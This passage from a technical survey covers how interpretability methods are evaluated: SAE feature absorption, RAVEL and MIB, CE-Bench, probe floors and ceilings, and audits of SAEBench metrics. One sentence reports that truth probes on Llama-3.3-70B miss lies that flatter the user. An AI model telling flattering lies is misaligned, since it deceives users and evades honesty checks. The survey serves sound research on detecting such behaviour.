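Absorption differs from *splitting*, in which several latents divide a concept in a way that people can recognise. For example, one SAE had a latent for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher looking for the concept can find both and use them together. With absorption, the exceptions can be scattered over any number of latents for particular words, and a researcher can't detect them from the main latent's strongest examples.

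### Measuring absorption

The *absorption rate* counts how often this happens. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Find the main latent, or the group of latents if the letter has split. They counted an additional latent as a split if it raised the F1 score of a small probe by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
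3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of switching off each active latent on the model's spelling.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect also points slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect clearly exceeds the runner-up's.

The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe gets right. If the probe correctly finds 500 words starting with S and 40 of them meet these conditions, the rate is 40/500, or 8%.

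Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. Changing these settings might reduce absorption but seems unlikely to remove it.

The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the definition leaves out cases where two specific latents share the role or where the main latent is only weakly active. The definition also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the prompt, and switching off latents at the original word no longer affects the answer.

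However, first letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word has one and so every latent for a particular word is a candidate for absorption. A concept with fewer specific cases might be affected less. But many concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, are general and have many specific cases, and nobody has a perfect list of examples of them that would reveal the gaps.

### Who receives the book

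A first letter is a property of one word, but *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used whole sentences, of a kind also used to test circuit-finding methods. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in about 99% of such sentences. Earlier research had found that some attention heads detect which name is repeated, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

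Three attributes describe each sentence for this purpose: the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a *supervised dictionary* with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. The dictionary approximates an activation as

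a ≈ ā + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where ā is the overall average. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with three active entries, so it can serve as a reference for what an SAE might achieve on the task.

They applied three tests to both kinds of dictionary:

- *Reconstruction.* Replace the activations in one group of attention heads with their reconstructions and measure whether the model still prefers the right name. Then do the opposite, keeping only what the reconstruction leaves out, and check that the preference disappears.
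- *Control.* Change one attribute and leave the others alone. With the supervised dictionary, changing the recipient from John to Mary means subtracting one vector and adding another. The edit succeeds if the model's next word is the same as when the researchers insert the activation from a real sentence with that change.
- *Interpretation.* Check whether single latents match an attribute value, such as "the recipient is Mary", or a simple combination of values.

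An SAE could pass the control test without representing the names and their order separately. If it had one latent for every combination of two names and an order, swapping one latent for another would make any edit perfectly by overwriting the whole description of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. The SAEs' results depended heavily on their training data. Standard SAEs trained only on sentences of this type reconstructed the activations well but were poor at control. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the same sentences came close to the supervised dictionary, even when an edit could remove only one latent and add one. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text were worse at both reconstruction and control than those trained on the task. Only these web-text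 SAEs resemble the ones researchers apply to language models in practice.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller experiment. They took a small model trained on children's stories and tested it on sentences about a child who loves, for example, cats and football. They trained TopK SAEs on the model's ordinary training text. Editing up to eight latents changed the child's favourite animal or sport less effectively than the supervised vectors did.

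### What the SAEs learned instead

An SAE can miss an attribute that the model uses. In one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name affect the output to a similar degree. Across a range of settings, SAEs trained on the task had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the recipients' names, but for at most 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the recipients were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shortened them in the activations, the SAEs had latents for more of the repeated names. A slightly stronger feature can apparently keep an SAE from learning a weaker one.

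The SAEs also divided the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. These sets were more alike across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so random overfitting does not fully explain the split.

The most serious objection is that the three attributes may not be the model's own. Names could have a shared component for typical gender, for example, plus a small correction for each name. Or the model could represent overlapping groups of names. Take four latents, for Mary or John, John or Anna, Anna or Tom, and Tom or Mary. The first two together identify John exactly. But if all the names are equally common, each of them has a precision of only 0.5 for John, and so an F1 of

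2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

A search for single-name latents with an F1 above 0.8 would find nothing, although the latents are quite useful for control. Changing John to Anna requires replacing just one of them. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs learned something closer to latents for overlapping groups of names than to one latent per name, so they prefer tests that use whichever latents work best.

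They also tested their choice of attributes against alternatives. One described the sentence by its first, second and third names, and it approximated the activations badly. Another gave each name a different vector depending on its position, but ended up reproducing the original three attributes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which discusses an earlier version of the work, accepts that a model need not use these attributes but concludes from the results that GPT-2 Small does. The evidence is good for this task, but it depended on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out in detail, and few tasks have such a circuit.

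### Moving Paris to Asia

Most things have several attributes. Paris, for example, is in Europe, its people speak French, and it has a latitude and a time zone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can find a part of the activation that carries one of these attributes and no others. Its dataset covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

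A method first proposes a feature for an attribute, such as a city's continent. The test then has two parts.

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The share of cases where the answer changes correctly is the *Cause* score.
2. Make the same replacement while the model runs on "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". The share of cases where other attributes stay the same is the *Iso* score, for isolation.

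The final score is the average of the two. The labels are facts about the world, but Huang and colleagues generally kept only the facts that the model states correctly, so the labels also describe the model's behaviour.

The best methods learn the feature from interventions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q, and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

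x ← x + QQᵀ(x′ − x)

where x comes from the sentence about Paris and x′ from the one about Tokyo. Training adjusts Q until the replacement changes the answer as required. A multi-task version also penalises changes to the other attributes. A neuron mask is similar but can only select single entries of the activation. For SAEs, which learn without labels, Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier to select the latents relevant to an attribute. The table shows the scores on Llama2-7B, in per cent.

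| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The baseline for these scores is about 50, because a method that changed nothing would have an Iso score near 100 and a Cause score near 0. The SAE scores slightly below that. This is partly because every replacement adds the SAE's reconstruction errors to the model, whereas the other methods leave the rest of the activation intact. The SAE was also small by later standards, with 16,384 latents trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. The multi-task methods had an advantage because they trained on the two things that the test measures.

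None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. Anthropic suggests that changing some attributes independently may be impossible without damaging the model. A perfect score may therefore be unachievable, but comparisons between methods on the same model would still be meaningful.

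Some of the labels are odd. A city's country determines its continent, yet a method that changes Paris's country to Japan gets full marks only if the model still places Paris in Europe. If the model derives the continent from the country, changing a feature that correctly captures the country would change both answers and lose points.

### SAE latents against single neurons

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Besides the circuit-finding tests described earlier, MIB tests whether a method can locate a known variable inside a model. These tests cover the attributes in RAVEL and tasks such as naming the recipient, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS again did best. SAE latents did no better than neurons (single entries of the activation), although training selected the most useful of each.

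This result is disappointing for SAEs, because researchers developed them to avoid the mixed meanings of single neurons. It also contrasts with the findings for Claude 3 Sonnet, where randomly chosen latents scored much higher than randomly chosen neurons in automated ratings of interpretability. The two results are compatible because a latent can have an obvious meaning and still work poorly for changing one fact, for instance when absorption has moved part of the fact into other latents.

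SAEs are still useful alongside the supervised methods, because DAS needs labels and pairs of sentences for every attribute it looks for. DAS shows how much better a method can do when researchers already know which attribute they want to find.

### Story pairs

Another way to check a single concept is to compare two inputs that differ in that concept alone. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tried this with 5,000 pairs of short stories. Each pair concerns one of 1,000 familiar subjects, and GPT-4.1 wrote both stories. For each story, they averaged every latent's activation over all the tokens, giving two lists of numbers, V₁ and V₂. The *contrastive score* is the largest difference for any latent, after rescaling:

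max |V₁ − V₂|

The *independence score* is the largest difference between V₁ + V₂ and its average over all pairs, so it is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. The final score is the sum of the two scores minus 0.25 times a measure of how many latents are active.

Gulko and colleagues compared their scores with those from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs in which a language model describes latents and then predicts when they are active. Across 48 SAEs, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, and they agreed on which SAE was better in 77% of pairs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. But Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these SAEs, so 0.71 somewhat overstates the agreement. The comparison also treats SAEBench's scores as the truth, although they are only a proxy for interpretability.

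A more basic weakness of CE-Bench is that the two stories in each pair differ in many ways at once. The introduction describes stories that differ in one attribute, but the instructions to GPT-4.1 called for stories that diverge widely in perspective, context or implication. A large difference in any latent raises the score, whether or not that latent represents the intended contrast. CE-Bench is inexpensive to run and needs no language model as a judge, but it lacks a known answer for each pair.

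Wider SAEs scored higher on CE-Bench, which Gulko and colleagues take as evidence that a larger dictionary separates concepts better. That may be true, but width alone could also raise the score, because the largest of 65,000 differences will tend to exceed the largest of 4,000 even if the latents are no better.

### Image pairs

Images allow stricter pairs, because an editing program can change one part of a picture and leave the rest. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They took bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes, used an image generator to change one attribute in each, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and removed failed edits by hand. For a second set, they removed one kind of object from everyday scenes.

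They first matched latents to labels on the original photographs. One latent may cover only some of the birds with a spotted breast, so they allowed up to three latents per attribute:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled images.
2. Set aside the images it covers, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Stop when another latent would no longer improve the F1 score of the group, which counts as active if any of its members is.

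This resembles board reconstruction in chess, where several narrow latents can together reveal one piece. Larger dictionaries produce more accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, a correction that CE-Bench lacks.

They then tested the matched latents on the edited pairs. Their score is

Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matching group is active. Suppose that in 100 pairs the edit replaces a solid breast with a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40 of them and the "solid" group switches off in 30, and nothing else changes, the score is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, out of a possible 2.

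Both the matching score and the editing score dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, with the editing score falling almost to zero. Three existing metrics failed this check on at least one dataset, and one of them gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Linear probes matched the labels considerably better than any SAE did, as they had for first letters.

A good match did not guarantee a good response to the edit. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but their editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs, and with one latent per object the correlation was negative. For example, a latent could match "boat" by responding to water, and would then stay active after the boat was removed. Researchers cannot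 detect this from ordinary labelled examples if boats and water nearly always appear together.

Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The advice may not transfer to language models, whose SAEs are many times larger. The image generator used for the edits might also alter more than the intended attribute, although latents for the other attributes remained stable. Still, unlike CE-Bench, their test includes a known change and a prediction, made before the edit, of which latents should respond.

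## Probe scores in a game and in text, measured against what the input gives away

Labels that anyone can check make a probe easy to score, but the score can still be hard to interpret. In chess, latents that scored perfectly on "the player is in check" turned out to depend on the plus sign in the written move. Similarly, in ordinary text, a probe that places towns on a map from a language model's activations may get much of its score from the spelling of the towns' names. To interpret that score, researchers need to know how well they could place the towns from spelling alone.

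### Control tasks and conditional probing

An early remedy, from Hewitt and Liang in 2019, was to test the probe itself on a *control task*, in which it predicts random tags assigned to words. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Their linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 percentage points against 26.0).

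The method assumes that activations contain no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because a probe that looked highly selective on other tests still got 74.48% of the random tags right. The word alone determines its tag, and activations usually contain information about which word it is.

Control tasks also can't reveal when a label can be read directly from the input. Suppose most positive reviews in a dataset contain the word "excellent". A probe for positive reviews could score well on the reviews and badly on random tags, even though a simple word count might classify the reviews just as well.

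Researchers had therefore also compared probes with a baseline, such as a probe on word vectors that ignore context, and subtracted one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a flaw in this. Imagine activations that carry only what the word itself leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in this sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline would score higher and the difference would be negative, although the activations add something the baseline lacks. Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes:

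gain = score(baseline and activation together) − score(baseline alone)

Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had lost some information about the words themselves, but it added nearly as much information beyond the words as the first layer did.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

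Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit to the comparison. Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, I the full input and O a chosen set of simple facts about the input. The *floor* is the best score that any predictor could reach from O:

floor = 1 − (average variance of T once O is known) / (variance of T)

The *ceiling* is the same expression with I in place of O, and the *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. These scores are R² values, the share of the variation in T that the predictions account for. For labels such as "true" and "false", Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is

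(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple facts allow, and 1 means it does as well as the full input allows.

In a model of gene activity in single cells, normalising the probe scores removed most of the difference between two datasets. Probes on the model's activations reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceilings were both 0.97, so the normalised scores were 0.57 and 0.52.

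### How headroom vanishes

Without headroom, even a perfect probe score is no evidence that the model has inferred anything. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish in two ways when T depends on the simple facts O and on a hidden variable Z, which the model has to infer from further evidence X.

In *weak target sensitivity*, T hardly depends on Z, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. A disc in the corner of an Othello board never flips, for example, so its colour depends only on who placed it, and a model gains nothing there by working out flips. The bound is

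headroom ≤ average of [L² × Var(Z given O)] / Var(T)

where L is the most that T can change per unit of Z.

In *weak identification*, X reveals little about Z, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. If a user gives no hint of their age in a conversation, no model can infer it. Here the bound is

headroom ≤ M² × MI(X; Z given O) / (2 × Var(T))

where M is the largest difference that Z can make to T, and MI (mutual information) measures how much X reveals about Z beyond what O does.

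Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. The hidden variable was how much the true effect differed between studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's score for one target fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the model still recovered about the same share of the information available. The raw score alone would have wrongly suggested that the representation had got worse, and so would conditional probing, because the gain over the floor roughly halved.

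### Othello without the flips

For Othello, Garg used the original Othello-GPT and 1,000 new games of random legal moves, with eight positions from each. He computed three floors, each from more facts about a square than the one before:

- *Position:* the move number and where the square is.
- *Recency:* also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the last move.
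- *Placement:* also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

None of them simulates flips, so the last is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The table shows accuracies for the floors and normalised scores for linear probes.

| Floor | Black/white: floor | Black/white: normalised | Mine/yours: floor | Mine/yours: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
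| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black, white and empty has an accuracy of 0.74. Against the placement floor, its score is

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

Both the 0.74 and the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found with these labels are about what a probe would score by finding the empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest.

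With the labels mine, yours and empty, a linear probe on the same model reaches 0.99 accuracy and recovers 92% of the headroom. The negative score therefore shows only that the 0.74 accuracy was not evidence of a board representation, not that the model lacks one. The raw accuracy alone could not have shown this.

The score of −0.30 also makes the linear probe look worse than it is, because the placement floor comes from decision trees, which can combine facts in ways a linear probe can't. With a linear floor of 0.76, the score is −0.07. Adding the activations to the placement facts changed the accuracy by −0.001 for black and white, but raised it by 0.18 for mine and yours. The conclusion is the same, but it is fairer to describe the first probe as no better than placement than as worse.

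Garg's black/white probe with a hidden layer reached 0.89, or 45% of the headroom. This figure is probably much too low. He trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and the original probes had an error rate of 1.7%, which would be roughly 90% of the headroom.

### Places on a map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and 19,838 in New York City, along with other sets of places, people, works and headlines. They trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name.

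Garg's baseline for these probes uses only the spelling of a name. It counts every sequence of two to four characters and is trained on the same data as the probe to predict locations from those counts. Some names contain part of the answer, because the dataset distinguishes counties with the same name by adding the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The table gives R² values for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 and 70 billion parameters.

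| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Normalised, 7B | Normalised, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

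Spelling accounts for about two thirds of the raw score on world places, but the probes still recover most of what is left. Raw scores can mislead. The smaller model scores 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment (films, songs and books), but spelling explains far more of the score for historical figures. This may be partly because no creator appears in both the training and test data for entertainment, so a classifier can't reuse what it has learned about a creator's name.

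The results for New York City are very different. The larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model's relative advantage was greatest on this dataset, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. The improvement could equally come from better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

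Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated a related problem. Even if the model had no map, a probe could get good coordinates by detecting which country a place is in and learning where each country lies. So they left whole countries or boroughs out of the training data and measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would score 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error for world places from about 0.07 to 0.16–0.17, still far better than chance. For New York City, the error with boroughs left out was 0.43–0.47, so this test gives little support for a city map either.

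A low score doesn't rule out a city map, because the activations might contain location information that the spelling lacks, even if they predict locations less well than the spelling does. Conditional probing could test this, but Garg applied it to Othello and the combined studies, not to place names.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) used a different floor for the same world places. It averages the GloVe vectors of the words in each name, which reflect the words that tend to appear near them in a large body of text. This floor reached an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and removing the directions associated with country names reduced these scores most. Both are lower than the 0.61 for spelling, although the word vectors contain some information about the world and the character counts don't. Combining the two might well give a higher floor than either alone,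 which would lower the language models' normalised scores.

### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. Each dataset follows a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "[number] is larger than [number]". Garg computed baseline scores from the words and characters of the statements.

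Within a single dataset, the floor was 0.46 for cities, where guessing gives 0.50, but 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". The number words are enough to predict most of the comparison answers, because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on these statements could score 0.99 without any general representation of truth.

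Testing a probe on a different dataset is more informative. The table shows the accuracy of floors and probes trained on one kind of statement and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
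| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the normalised score is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. In the bottom row, every cue the classifier learned from "larger than" predicts the wrong answer for "smaller than", so the classifier gets everything wrong. Garg doesn't normalise scores when the floor is this far below chance. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe fails in almost the same way, which suggests that the probe had learned something closer to "the first number is big" than to "this is true".

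A floor near 0.50 is easy to beat, since number words can't help with Spanish vocabulary. Beating it rules out simple wording cues but leaves other explanations open. Marks and Tegmark considered one, that the probe detects whether a text is probable. For the translations, a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the model gives it, and probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text are also accurate. For translations with "not", the correlation is −0.89, so a probe for probable text should fail badly. The truth probes still reached 0.96 and 0.99, which makes the second row better evidence than the first.

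Later work has found limits to this transfer. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts are nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4–10 they swap true and false on statements containing "not". The problem disappears in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transfer well between five types of truth but miss lies that flatter the user.

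### Users in role-played chats

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. In the training conversations, GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played a user with a given attribute. A *reading* probe takes the activation after a prompt that asks the model about the user, while a *control* probe takes it at the end of the user's message and is used to steer the model.

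Garg's floor is a classifier that uses counts of short word and character sequences in the conversation. The last column shows its accuracy when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

| Attribute | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor across chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
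| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's 95% interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The user's messages alone give a floor of 0.91–0.98, so the cues are in what the invented users write, as expected, because the role-play instructions asked for conversations that reflect the attribute. The lower scores in the last column suggest that some of the cues belong to GPT-3.5's style rather than to the attribute.

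Normalised scores are of little use here because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. Normalising turns a two-point lead for gender into 0.27 and a one-point deficit for education into −0.24.

Chen and colleagues argue that the probes detect more than what is in the text because their accuracy rises with depth. But later layers can gather more cues from the whole conversation into one activation, so accuracy could rise even if every cue is in the wording. Their results with real people are better evidence, since real users don't write to display an attribute. The probes were right 78% of the time after six turns, but without a text floor for those conversations, it is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the model. Chen and colleagues also changed the model's answers by steering with the control probes, which is a separate kind of evidence that doesn't depend on a text floor.

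### A known ceiling and an assumed one

In Othello, the moves fix the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for the text studies in the same way, because predicting where a town lies or whether a statement is true takes knowledge that isn't in the probe's training data. Garg therefore sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive score. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the larger model would score

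(0.91 − 0.61) / (0.95 − 0.61) = 0.88

instead of 0.77. A better text classifier would push the score the other way. With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 1, it would be 0.70.

The floors differ too. The facts about an Othello square leave out information needed to work out the flips, but the character sequences in a place name leave out so little that a geographer could use them to find the town. Under the strict definition, the floor for text would be nearly as high as the ceiling. Garg acknowledges this and instead measures what a classifier can learn from the probe's training data. The part of the probe's score above this floor is what the language model contributes, either by computing something or by remembering it from training.

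The baseline for text, meaning the score a classifier can reach from the words alone, depends on how much training data the classifier gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. For sentiment, a similar classifier reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses activations. This gap is more likely to reflect something the model computes, because phrases like "not bad" are hard to judge from separate words.

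Researchers who choose the floor after seeing the scores can reach almost any conclusion they like. The linear black/white probe for Othello recovers a third of the headroom above the position floor and none above the placement floor. Using a program that plays out every flip as the floor would set it at 1 and leave no headroom. Garg recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when none is obviously right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule and counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt's text and a guesser that always gives the most common answer.

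Another option is to choose texts whose wording reveals less about the correct label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right for 60% of these queries, compared with 36–39% for classifiers given only the text.

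## Testing the benchmarks used on language models

Concepts with checkable labels make up only a small part of what a language model represents, so researchers use a collection of proxy metrics to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more broadly. They can't check these scores against the model's true features, but they can test whether the metrics give sensible scores. They can score the same SAE twice, an SAE they have deliberately broken, or an SAE that contains the true features because they wrote those features themselves.

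### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the usual collection of benchmarks for SAEs. It combines eight measures, which the paper applied to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Besides reconstruction, five of the measures are commonly used to judge an SAE's overall quality.

*Sparse probing* uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a review is positive. For each question, the evaluator picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trains a small classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, the score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent.

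*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts from a classifier with a bias. The evaluator trains it to tell professors from nurses, but only on male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender as easily as on profession. The evaluator then switches off the latents that contribute most to detecting gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(accuracy afterwards − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

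If these accuracies are 0.74, 0.60 and 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The evaluator switches off the latents most relevant to one class and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If the dentist probe's accuracy falls by 0.20 and the others' by 0.02, the score is 0.18.

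*Automated interpretation* uses a language model to describe a latent and then predict from the description which of 14 new texts activate it. Ten of the 14 are random texts, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would have an accuracy of about 0.71, and only scores above that are useful.

*RAVEL* tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing the others. Huang and colleagues chose the latents with a linear classifier, but SAEBench selects them with a mask trained on the same two things the test measures. This probably helps explain why SAEs score around 0.70 on SAEBench's version, when the SAE in the original study scored below 0.50. A supervised method reached 0.87 on SAEBench's version.

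Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of these eight measures at typical L0 values, despite somewhat worse reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Two of the five are SCR and TPP, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs depends partly on whether those two scores are reliable.

### The same SAE, scored five times

Chanin audited these scores in 2026. He also included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He first ran every test five times on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, using different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the runs was noise.

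He used the standard deviation s of the five scores to calculate how far apart the scores of two SAEs, with one run each, must be before the difference can be distinguished from random variation between runs. The threshold is about 3.93 × s. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
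| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. Chanin treats 10 latents as the standard setting, while Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results. Using 20 hardly helps, since the standard deviation is still 36% of the average.

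RAVEL's score varied by only 0.001, but the two parts it averages were much less stable. The part that measures whether the intended fact changes varied by 0.019, and the part that measures whether other facts stay the same varied by 0.018. Evidently, when one part goes up, the other goes down by about as much.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. If a metric is good, its scores should rise as an SAE learns. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell. With only 10 switched off, TPP rose slightly for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens.

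Chanin counts a score that falls during training as a clear failure of the benchmark. This is slightly hasty, because some faults could get worse with training. For instance, an SAE might absorb more of its general latents into specific ones as it gets better at keeping its activations sparse, and a score that measured this should fall. But SCR and TPP also did badly in the third test, where this explanation doesn't apply.

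The training runs also show how well each score separates different SAEs. Chanin divided the spread in each score across the four SAEs by the score's variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for plain reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretation. These four SAEs were deliberately very different, whereas researchers trying to improve an SAE usually have to compare much more similar ones.

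Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, with a single setting changed between variants. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the rest, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Different scores also ranked the variants differently. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

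### A perfect SAE below eleven trained ones

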